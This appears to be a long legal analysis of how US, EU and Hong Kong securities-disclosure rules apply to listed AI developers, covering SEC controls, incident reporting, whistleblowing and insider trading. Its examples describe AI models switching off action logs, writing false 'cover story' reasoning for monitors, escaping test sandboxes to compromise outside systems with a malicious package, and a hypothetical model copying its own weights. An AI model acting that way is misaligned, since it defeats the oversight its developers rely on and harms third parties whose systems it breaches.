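After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC (2002) required companies to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures" and to evaluate them regularly. Exchange Act Rule 13a-15 (eCFR, *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*) defines these as the methods a company uses to make sure it records, processes, summarizes and reports the information required in its periodic reports on time. They include a way of getting that information to the chief executive and finance chief early enough for them to decide what to disclose.

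Management, including both officers, must evaluate the controls at the end of every quarter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 229.307 (Item 307) Disclosure controls and procedures* then requires the company to publish the officers' conclusion on whether the controls work. The officers' personal certifications in each 10-K and 10-Q cover the controls as well as the accuracy of the report, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Disclosure Controls and Procedures & Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. An officer who later says they were never told about a test result must therefore explain why they certified the controls meant to bring such results to them.

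The rule has applied to Anthropic since its shares listed. It did not cover the prospectus, but directors and underwriters still had reason to ask questions then, because they would have to show a reasonable investigation to defend against a Section 11 claim. The rule does not yet apply to OpenAI. Anthropic's first 10-K, for 2026, is due by the end of March 2027 and will probably be the first report in which its officers report their conclusions on the controls.

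### Activision Blizzard and the duty to collect

The video game company Activision Blizzard told investors that it might struggle to attract and keep skilled staff. According to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023), the company had no controls between 2018 and 2021 for collecting and analyzing complaints of workplace misconduct across its separate business units. Managers therefore could not tell how many complaints there were or how serious they were, and never assessed whether investors needed to know about them. The company settled for $35 million without admitting or denying the findings, and the settlement also covered a whistleblower violation.

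The SEC alleged that the company had failed to gather the information it needed to check its warning about staff, not that the warning was misleading. FindLaw's *Proactive Planning Key to Effective Disclosure Controls and Procedures* had pointed out that the SEC could act on poor procedures even if they led to no flawed disclosure.

SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented in *The SEC Levels Up* (Peirce, 2023), arguing that the rule covers only information a company is "required" to disclose, and that her colleagues had stretched it to anything "relevant" to deciding whether disclosure is required. If misconduct complaints must go to the disclosure committee because they might affect retention, she saw no reason to exempt changes in office amenities. She also found it odd to call the missing information relevant when the SEC had found nothing wrong with the disclosure made without it.

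Her reading fits the text of the rule better, but it is hard to apply because a company can't know whether it must disclose a fact until someone has looked at it. Her worry about limits is also weaker for an AI developer, because a test in which a model evades its monitors is direct evidence about a risk that Anthropic has described to investors at length, while harassment complaints bear on staff turnover only indirectly.

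No court ruled on the Activision theory because the company settled, but in 2024 a judge dismissed the SEC's disclosure controls claim against SolarWinds. SolarWinds had a system that scored security incidents and sent the serious ones to executives, but its staff had scored two incidents too low. The judge treated this as an error in using a reasonable system, which does not prove that the system was defective. A developer that builds a sensible process and sometimes misjudges a finding is therefore in a much better position than one with no process.

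### One finding on its way to the 10-K

In a hypothetical case, engineers at a listed developer use an unreleased model to write code. On February 2 a researcher finds that in 7 of 5,000 tasks the model switched off the software that records its actions. The annual report is due in eight weeks. A workable process for getting the finding into the report has seven steps, and the finding can be lost or distorted at any of them.

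1. **Safety team.** The researcher reports the result that day, with the test conditions. The usual failure is that the team fixes the problem and moves on, because to them it is ordinary research. In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial, a title insurer, about $488,000 after its security staff found a flaw that exposed customers' documents and the executives who later made public statements about it did not know of their finding.
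2. **Incident log.** One log takes entries from every team and gives each a severity score. If staff log 2,000 events a quarter, 20 of them matter to investors, and the scoring catches 75% of those, then five never get any further, however carefully people read the rest. Someone should reread a sample of the low scores.
3. **Disclosure committee.** Managers from finance, legal and investor relations decide what might be material. They need a safety researcher in the room who can explain whether 7 in 5,000 is alarming. A committee that meets only after the lawyers have finished the draft will tend to defend the draft.
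4. **Counsel.** The lawyers compare the finding with the existing text, see that the draft warns that models "could" evade monitoring, and correct the tense. They may instead soften the finding until it disappears. Some companies also copy lawyers on everything in the hope of keeping it secret, but attorney-client privilege protects a request for legal advice and not the fact that the model turned off its logs.
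5. **Auditors.** They need to know whether the finding could lead to a loss that belongs in the accounts. Finance may tell them only about lawsuits already filed. Directors may also assume that the auditors checked the safety passages, which is not what an audit of the accounts is for.
6. **Board.** Directors hear the result, and any disagreement about it, before they sign. By this point "7 of 5,000" may have become "isolated anomalies."
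7. **Filing.** The officers ask the safety lead whether anything has changed since the draft. If nobody asks, a rerun in late March that finds 60 cases in 5,000 will miss the report.

Many companies add a smaller certification, in which the head of each team signs a statement every quarter that the passages about the team's work are accurate. This takes little effort and gives a safety lead who disagrees with the wording a formal chance to refuse to sign.

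The board's step also matters under state law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for hearing about food safety. Model safety is about as central to an AI developer's business as food safety was to that company's.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), shows that a developer can have an elaborate process for handling safety concerns without connecting it to its securities filings. Staff can take a safety concern to the Compliance team, which consults experts and may pass it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a safety committee of the board. The process is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Nothing in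 it calls for anyone to consider what investors have been told about the concern, or to inform the people who prepare filings. OpenAI is private and does not yet need to link the process to filings, but it will when it lists.

### What staff estimates can prove

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two colleagues still at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Hubinger, the alignment science lead, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of extinction at more than 10% and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to get a plan for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that no dependable technique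 for aligning AI exists yet, only ways to "nudge AIs towards better behavior."

Statements like these matter in court because they can show what a company knew. They are evidence of scienter under Rule 10b-5, and they may show that an uncertainty was "known" under Item 303. The company's knowledge is irrelevant to its own liability under Section 11, but a director who claims to have investigated reasonably will struggle to defend that claim if nobody spoke to the head of alignment science.

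They are also unusually easy to get. Investors normally have to plead fraud before they can see internal documents, so they often rely on anonymous former employees. In this case, a named, serving manager published his view about seven weeks before the public filing.

Publicity also helps the company. Investors could read Hubinger's post, so it became part of the total mix of information, and a buyer can't easily claim that Anthropic hid it. A private memo with the same content would be far more damaging, because it would show that managers knew something investors did not. Fraud liability might therefore give staff a reason to stop writing estimates down.

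### When one person's view is the company's knowledge

Courts differ on whose state of mind counts as the company's under Rule 10b-5. The Ninth Circuit, in *Glazer Capital v. Magistri* (2008), looked to the individuals who made the false statement. The Sixth Circuit, in *Omnicare* (2014), also counted people who supplied information for the statement or helped to draft, review or approve it. In the *Tellabs* litigation, the Seventh Circuit accepted that a statement might be so dramatically false that someone senior must have known. Its hypothetical example was General Motors announcing sales of a million SUVs when it had sold none.

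A researcher's view is stronger evidence of what a company knew if it reached the people who signed the filing. In the *Alphabet* case, Google's legal and policy staff described the Google+ bug in a memo for executives and warned that disclosing it would attract regulators' attention. The Ninth Circuit found a strong inference that the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, knew about the problem when Alphabet filed its reports. The same warning would have been much weaker evidence if it had been written only in an engineer's notebook.

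A view's subject matters as much as who holds it. The table applies this to the 2026 statements and to an earlier one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

| Statement | Fact or estimate | Value to an investor who sues |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: no plan yet for superintelligence | Mostly fact, about work he leads | High, if a filing implies that a plan exists |
| Hubinger: above 10% within a decade | Personal estimate | Shows that a senior expert held this view, not that the figure is right |
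| Marks: no reliable way to align AI | Expert judgment on the state of the field | Moderate, since outside researchers can judge this too |
| Amodei: 10% to 25% | Personal estimate by a signer | High on what he believed, low on whether investors were deceived |
| Coxon: executives are more frightened in private | Second-hand report | Low without names, dates and words |

Even the "no plan" statement is disputable, because Anthropic could reply that it has a large research program, which Hubinger considers inadequate. The extinction estimate is less certain still, because it isn't based on any measurement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a laboratory a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The company does know that its head of alignment science holds this opinion. That can still matter, because a company may be liable for a reassuring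 opinion it gives investors if it omits its own experts' doubts.

Amodei is different because he signs the filings, so the company knows what he believes. What he believes is less clear. Nolan says Amodei puts the chance of humanity's destruction at 10% to 25%, but Axios reports that he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," which could include disasters that most people survive. An investor's lawyer would have to establish which event he meant.

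Marks wrote that he was posting in a personal capacity. That probably keeps his post from being Anthropic's own statement, but he still knows what he learned at work. He also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. A letter from July gives this some support. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among more than 1,100 staff at frontier companies who asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

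An employee's opinion about safety is just one of several views within the company when colleagues with the same evidence disagree and the company has not acted on it. It starts to look like the company's own view once managers delay a model or change a budget because of it. The Supreme Court in *Basic* told judges to look for this sort of conduct.

### The report on unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) was published five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

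A split like that is weak evidence that either company knew its models were unreleasable. The test results behind it are more useful to a plaintiff. Mills' sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written false "cover story" reasoning for their monitors. Those results have dates and authors, and a disclosure committee should have seen them regardless of what the staff concluded.

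Section 11 liability depends on what was true on November 18. By then Anthropic had disclosed that its models conceal their objectives and had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, so the only new information in news of bad behavior would be its severity. Anthropic's warning that models "may" advance faster than its safeguards is harder to assess. If managers had concluded by November 18 that this had already happened, investors could make the argument that succeeded against Funko. Mills quotes a September post by Anthropic's alignment lead that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." The word "becoming" leaves the company some room to argue that it had not happened yet, though perhaps not much.

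If managers thought the next model was reasonably likely to stay inside the company, and expected revenue depended on selling it, Item 303 may also have required them to tell investors. Anthropic told Mills that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us," and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model for security reasons. The delay is better evidence of that willingness than any poll of employees, because managers accepted a cost. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and it will need to reflect that in its draft S-1 before the filing takes effect.

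Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon making nearly the opposite accusation, that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear privately. Executives who know the danger and play it down risk a fraud claim. If executives are merely out of touch, scienter is hard to prove, but the company may have the same fault the SEC charged at Activision.

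### Going to the SEC without permission

When the internal route fails, an employee can go to the SEC. Rule 21F-17, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible violation. The ban includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report. National Law Review noted that the rule begins with "no person," so it seemingly applies far beyond listed companies.

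The SEC strictly interprets its rule against impeding people from talking to it. Activision's separation agreements let former employees talk to the agency but required them to notify the company if SEC staff asked them for information. The SEC treated this as a violation, though it knew of nobody the clause had stopped from coming forward. Commissioner Peirce objected that a duty to notify the company doesn't impede anyone. Her colleagues were more realistic about how employees behave, since few would contact the SEC if doing so could mean having to tell a former employer.

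OpenAI faced a similar accusation while it was private. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and on July 1 their lawyers wrote to ask its chairman, Gary Gensler, to investigate, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC rewards for successful tips. They also argued that later reforms should not spare OpenAI a penalty, since the SEC had sanctioned the engineering contractor KBR in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording.

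The complaint does not seem to have led to any SEC enforcement action. The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that the agency had responded to the whistleblowers, but the newspaper could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation. On August 1 Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. OpenAI does not seem to have answered publicly.

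The January 2026 version of OpenAI's written policy explicitly allows staff to report to the SEC or another authority at any time without telling the company. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in these protected reports.

Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC about possible breaches of securities law, and a dangerous model is not in itself such a breach. A researcher who believes that a model is dangerous *and* that the 10-K describes it as safe can report a possible breach. Listing therefore widens the protection in practice, because a listed company makes many more statements to investors that a safety finding could contradict. The rule does not protect people who talk to journalists, as Mills' sources did. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation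 has covered only people who have reported to the SEC. This gives a careful employee a reason to report there before using the internal hotline, or as well as using it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers who work inside the company can also report bad news. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

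The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's position, because examiners have legal powers and METR is there by agreement. Still, evaluators weaken a company's control over what investors learn. An executive can leave an employee's memo unread, but a finding that METR is about to publish will reach investors anyway, so the disclosure committee has a strong reason to ask for the draft. A report that managers received before signing a 10-K is also strong evidence of what they knew, and it comes from people whose careers do not depend on the company.

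Redactions need the same care as the filing. Suppose METR reports that a model passed nine tests and failed a tenth, and the developer redacts the tenth because the details would help attackers. The redaction may be proper, but the developer tells investors a half-truth if it then says that independent evaluators confirmed nine results without mentioning that there was a tenth.

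## Reporting a safety incident after listing

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its developer's intended limits. When a listed developer's disclosure committee learns of one, it has four questions to answer, usually with incomplete facts:

1. Does a rule require a report now?
2. Was an earlier statement false, or has the incident made one misleading?
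3. Does the next 10-Q or 10-K have to cover the incident?
4. Must insiders stop trading?

A company may be free to say nothing about an incident for three months even though its staff are barred from selling shares during that time. Lawyers therefore tend to deal with staff trading first, because closing the trading window takes one email and the other questions can take days to answer.

### Is a report due now?

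A listed US company can legally wait to disclose most news. As Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), "We do not have a system of continuous disclosure." Between periodic reports, a company generally has to file only if an event is listed on Form 8-K. The closest entry to an AI accident is Item 1.05, which the SEC added in 2023 for material cybersecurity incidents.

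The company must file a Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so it can't put off the decision to extend the deadline. The 8-K describes the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects on the company. If some of those facts are still missing, the company files without them and amends the form later. It can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US Attorney General can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety.

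The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The definition appears in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking associations. Information systems include those the company uses but doesn't own, such as rented servers, and both accidents and attacks can qualify as incidents.

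Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model can reliably help someone make a nerve agent and lies to researchers who ask about it. Item 1.05 doesn't apply, because nobody has broken into the developer's systems and no data has leaked. No other mandatory item covers the finding either, though some of its consequences might require an 8-K, such as a customer terminating a material contract (Item 1.02) or a senior executive resigning (Item 5.02).

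The company can still report the result under Item 8.01, an optional category for other events it thinks investors would want to know about. In 2024 the SEC's staff encouraged companies to use an item such as 8.01 for cybersecurity incidents that are immaterial or that they haven't finished assessing, and to reserve Item 1.05 for material ones. But an optional report is a new statement that investors can challenge as a half-truth, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise against filing one.

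### Earlier statements that turn out to be wrong

A company has a duty to correct a statement that was wrong when the company made it, even if the company honestly believed it. Some courts also recognize a duty to update a statement that was right at first but that later events made misleading.

Suppose a developer's 10-K, filed in March, states that none of its models has ever gained access to an outside system. In May, the developer discovers that one did so in January. The statement was false when filed, and the developer should correct it promptly. If the first such access instead happened in May, the statement was true when filed, and it is much less certain that the developer has a duty to update it.

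*Gallagher* involved the second kind of case. Abbott, a healthcare company, filed its 10-K on March 9, 1999. Eight days later the Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter threatening severe consequences over its manufacturing, and Abbott eventually paid a $100 million fine. The Seventh Circuit held that the letter could not make the 10-K incorrect, because the agency sent it after Abbott filed. The Second and Third Circuits recognize a narrow duty to update, mainly for statements that investors would assume still hold, such as a company's debt target. The Ninth Circuit has not clearly adopted such a duty.

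A developer can mostly avoid the problem by dating its claims. "As of March 1, our reviews had found no such access" is more likely to stay accurate than "our models do not access outside systems."

### The next periodic report

Even if an incident didn't require an 8-K, the company may still have to disclose it in the next 10-Q or 10-K, as a change to the risk factors, a material lawsuit or a known uncertainty. The company can't keep saying that such an incident "may" happen when it already has.

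Under accounting rules, a company must record a loss as soon as the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Suppose a coding agent has destroyed customers' data, and the developer expects to pay between $80 million and $200 million, with no figure in that range more likely than another. The developer records $80 million as a cost and, if the amount is material, discloses that it could lose up to $120 million more. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company discloses it in the notes to its accounts instead of recording it as a cost.

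How long investors wait depends on the filing schedule. If an incident happens on August 20, a large company's next 10-Q is due on November 9, about 12 weeks later. Under the SEC's proposal for optional half-yearly reports, the next scheduled document could be the 10-K, due on March 1, more than six months after the incident. The proposal had not been adopted by November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms.

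### When insiders must stop trading

Employees and others who owe a duty to the company's shareholders may not trade its shares while they know material information that the public doesn't, even when the company has no duty to publish it. The same rule applies to the company, so it shouldn't buy back shares or sell new ones until the information is public.

In August 2017, Jun Ying, a technology executive at the credit bureau Equifax, inferred from his team's work that the company had suffered a large data breach. Nobody had officially told him that the breach was at Equifax. He exercised his stock options and sold the shares for more than $950,000. Equifax announced the breach ten days later. Ying avoided a loss of over $117,000 and later went to prison for four months.

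Engineers at an AI developer could easily learn of a safety incident before investors do. If 200 people can read the incident log, the company may have to stop all 200 from trading its shares, along with anyone they have told. An executive can keep selling shares under an automatic plan, but only if they adopted the plan before learning of the incident and the required waiting period has passed.

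Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on November 19, the first day of trading. The timing was sensible because the prospectus had taken effect the day before and should have contained everything material. But an employee who knew of a serious test result missing from the prospectus would have faced the same legal problem as Ying.

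### Two cases from 2026 and a hypothetical break-in

Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when the following events became public, so neither had to file an 8-K, though Anthropic later reported its own incidents in its S-1. A listed developer would have had to assess whether each event required an 8-K.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that they then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the damage was to someone else's systems, but the models had first defeated the security of OpenAI's own test environment, so the escape arguably fits the definition in Item 1.05. Had OpenAI been listed, it would have had to decide whether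 the incident was material. If it was, the company would have had to file an 8-K within four business days of that decision. If not, it would still have had to consider the incident when preparing its August 10-Q.

In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks what could substitute for scienter if AI agents commit a financial crime and no person is behind it. This gap matters less for disclosure than for market manipulation by an agent, because people approve a company's filings and courts can ask what those people knew.

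OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic began the search on July 23, had found three incidents by the next day, and published them on July 30. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported them the same day. In each incident, a model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

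Item 1.05 probably wouldn't have applied to Anthropic, because the data at risk belonged to other organizations and the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. The security company, if listed, would have had a clearer reason to consider an 8-K than Anthropic, whose model attacked it. If the item had applied and Anthropic had decided on July 24 that the incidents were material, its deadline would have been July 30, the day it published.

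A listed Anthropic would probably have described the incidents in its August 10-Q, and would soon have had to review that description. In August it found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the discovery on September 10. If the 10-Q had stated that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access three times, it would have been wrong when filed, and Anthropic would have had a duty to correct it if the error was material. The statement "Our review identified three incidents" would have been accurate. The total of four also depends on what the company counts, because the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

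Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. An honest opinion doesn't become fraudulent because the company later changes its mind, and Anthropic presented the July post as its current understanding. But a filing that repeated the July explanation after September would have been hard to defend.

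Anthropic has raised its published rating of misalignment risk and attributed the increase to these disclosures, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A later 10-K likewise could not present the old rating as current.

Neither case fits Item 1.05 as neatly as an ordinary break-in would. Suppose a security firm's AI agents enter a listed developer's business systems without permission. They access internal messages and some customers' contact details, but no model weights or source code.

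This would probably be less dangerous to the public than either of the real cases, but it is much closer to what the SEC had in mind, because someone has got into the company's own systems and reached information stored there. The firm might point to the developer's bug-bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. But if the agents went beyond the program's rules, their access was "unauthorized" and therefore within the definition.

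Whether the intrusion is material is harder to judge. A leak of contact details would rarely matter much to a very large developer, though even a minor leak might worry customers who chose it for its security. If the developer judged the intrusion immaterial, it could stay silent or disclose it voluntarily under Item 8.01. It would still have to state in its next 10-K whether past cybersecurity incidents had materially affected it.

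### Safety laws with their own deadlines

Some newer laws require developers to report incidents to a regulator regardless of their effect on investors. These laws also apply to private companies, so staying unlisted doesn't exempt OpenAI.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
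| New York, RAISE Act | A similar list of incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm | Duty in force since August 2025; the European Commission gained power to fine in August 2026 |

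California's SB 53 requires developers to report a safety incident within 15 days, but it defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

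Anthropic's published compliance framework for SB 53 covers how it responds to safety incidents. In a separate framework with its own definitions, Anthropic counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt. That is better than a rule that requires injury, since people could use stolen weights to cause harm years later.

Anthropic's four incidents probably did not meet California's definition, because they injured nobody and the company found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's case comes closer because its models did break through a control, but it isn't clear that they deceived anyone to do so. Europe's code is broader. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which could well cover both companies' incidents. A developer might therefore have to report the same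 event in the EU but not to California or the SEC.

### Reports that investors may read later

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a listed developer discovers that a model it uses for coding has deceived its monitors and copied its own weights to an outside server. It decides that day that this is a critical safety incident, and a week later that it is material to investors. Its deadlines would be:

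- **March 4:** New York
- **March 6:** the European Commission's AI Office
- **March 12:** the SEC, under Item 1.05
- **March 16:** California

The company knows least about an incident when it sends its first report, so later reports may differ. For example, it might tell New York State that the model may have copied all of its own weights, then learn by March 12 that the transfer failed after 3%. The 8-K can give the lower figure because the company can show when and why its estimate changed. The company would be in serious trouble if it told the state that a complete copy was missing but described the incident to investors only as "anomalous network activity."

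California exempts these reports from its public records law, so investors may not see them for a long time. But the SEC can demand them, an employee can hand them over, and shareholders can obtain them once a lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss. A report is also evidence that the company knew of the incident by the date it was filed. After March 4, no executive who approved the report could claim not to have known of the incident, and anyone who sold shares on March 5 would face serious questions about whether they knew of it when they sold.

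A developer that reports deception under SB 53 accepts that the behavior showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. "Materially" has a different meaning in securities law, and a risk to the public may be immaterial to shareholders. Even so, a plaintiff would compare the report with a 10-Q that described the company's risks as unchanged. The simplest precaution is for one person to keep a dated record of the facts and check every report against it, including those to foreign regulators.

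### Europe and Hong Kong

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a listed company must publish as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to significantly affect the share price. Hong Kong has required much the same since 2013, and companies there must publish "as soon as reasonably practicable." In both places, a company could have to announce the nerve-agent result from the earlier example immediately, even though no one had breached any system.

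The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax therefore have a broader duty to publish than Anthropic does. Hong Kong's rule also covers information that an officer *ought* reasonably to have learned while doing their job, so a company gains little by keeping bad test results from its managers.

The EU and Hong Kong both let companies delay or withhold some information. An EU company can delay disclosure if publication would harm its legitimate interests, provided that it keeps the information secret and the delay doesn't mislead the public. Hong Kong lets companies withhold trade secrets as long as they keep them confidential, and a developer might try to describe a model's weakness as a trade secret. Under both systems, as in the United States, a company can keep a dangerous result private if it wouldn't move the share price.

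### Proposals for an AI incident item

Some researchers want the SEC to close the gap in the 8-K. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small language model to sort the 7,440 filings with enough text by tone:

| Tone | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
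| Positive | 4,952 | 66.6% |
| Negative | 1,367 | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15.1% |

The paper's summary describes about two-thirds of the filings as "overwhelmingly positive." Most concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies used Item 8.01, which is optional, more than any other item. The paper interprets this as a sign that companies are unsure where to report AI events or when they are material enough to report under another item. The largest technology companies made few of the filings. Amazon made the most among them, with 14.

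These figures are weaker evidence of concealment than they appear. Companies routinely file 8-Ks about deals, and the paper doesn't compare the tone of AI filings with that of other 8-Ks. Most of the companies use AI rather than develop frontier models, so many may have had no safety incident to report. The results do suggest that companies will report little bad news if the only category for it is optional.

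Strauss and colleagues propose a mandatory 8-K item for AI incidents, modeled on Item 1.05. They define an incident as a development arising from the use of AI that has a meaningful effect on the business. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of a supplier's model. A change to a model would not be enough without such an effect. They also want:

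- SEC guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material
- a standing section on AI in the 10-K, with machine-readable labels so that analysts can compare companies
- continued enforcement against misleading claims about AI
- tighter limits on how much money a company can raise, and from how many investors, while staying private

The last proposal was aimed partly at Anthropic, which has since listed, and at OpenAI, which has not.

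The proposed item would remove the requirement that an incident endanger the company's own systems. It might have covered the Hugging Face attack if customers had left OpenAI as a result. It would not cover the nerve-agent result until that result affected the business, perhaps by delaying a release. This trigger is deliberate and reflects the view that disclosure should follow economic effects, not abstract capabilities. It keeps the item within the SEC's remit but leaves out some of the most important warnings about a frontier model.

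On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The committee, which called current disclosure practice uneven, also recommended that companies report separately on AI's material effects on their internal operations and on consumers. The recommendation doesn't bind the SEC, and the article's summary of it includes no duty to report incidents as they happen.

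In remarks to the committee that same day, SEC chairman Atkins declined to mandate AI-specific disclosures, SIFMA notes. The banking associations behind the letter approve, and want the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 as well. They argue that a special item gives one kind of risk too much prominence, and that existing rules require companies to disclose anything material. They also object to the separate annual disclosures on cybersecurity, which they say cost a lot, help attackers and have become similar across companies. When the SEC (2026) proposed repealing its climate disclosure rules in May, it gave similar reasons, including that disclosure rules should not in practice dictate how companies behave.

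The associations are right that a required section can turn into boilerplate, but their claim that the existing rules are enough is less convincing on timing. Companies publish risk factors and management's discussion on a fixed schedule, and the associations' alternative for urgent news, Item 8.01, is optional.

Reporting quickly can also lead to errors. Anthropic published within a week of starting its search, and by its own account its wish to disclose quickly limited both the search and the analysis. It missed one incident and misjudged the cause of the others. An AI incident item would need a deadline that runs from the decision on materiality and a simple way to amend the first report, both of which Item 1.05 already has.

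## Speaking in public about AGI, forecasts and safety

Investors learn about a frontier developer from much more than its SEC filings. Its chief executive gives interviews and writes essays, and its researchers post online. It releases each major model with a system card, a technical report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Most frontier developers also publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers they test for and what they plan to do if they find them.

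Investors can base a Rule 10b-5 claim on a listed developer's public statements about AGI, forecasts or safety, because the rule covers misleading statements made "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security. In 1968, the Second Circuit ruled on a press release in which Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, had played down rumors of a major ore discovery. The court held that the phrase covers any statement a company makes in a way reasonably calculated to influence investors, even if the company isn't trading its own shares. Once a developer is listed, someone who buys its shares could sue over a misleading system card without having read it.

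An investor must show that the person or company being sued made the statement. Under *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content. An essay by Dario Amodei about Anthropic's models would probably count as the company's statement as well as his own. A researcher's personal post usually would not count as the company's statement unless the company repeated or endorsed it.

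### Praise, opinion, forecast and fact

Courts hold that a reasonable investor would not rely on vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. In the SEC's suit against SolarWinds, the judge dismissed claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company described its commitment "to high security standards" and its "heavy-duty hygiene," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024). Those phrases were too vague to check against what the company did.

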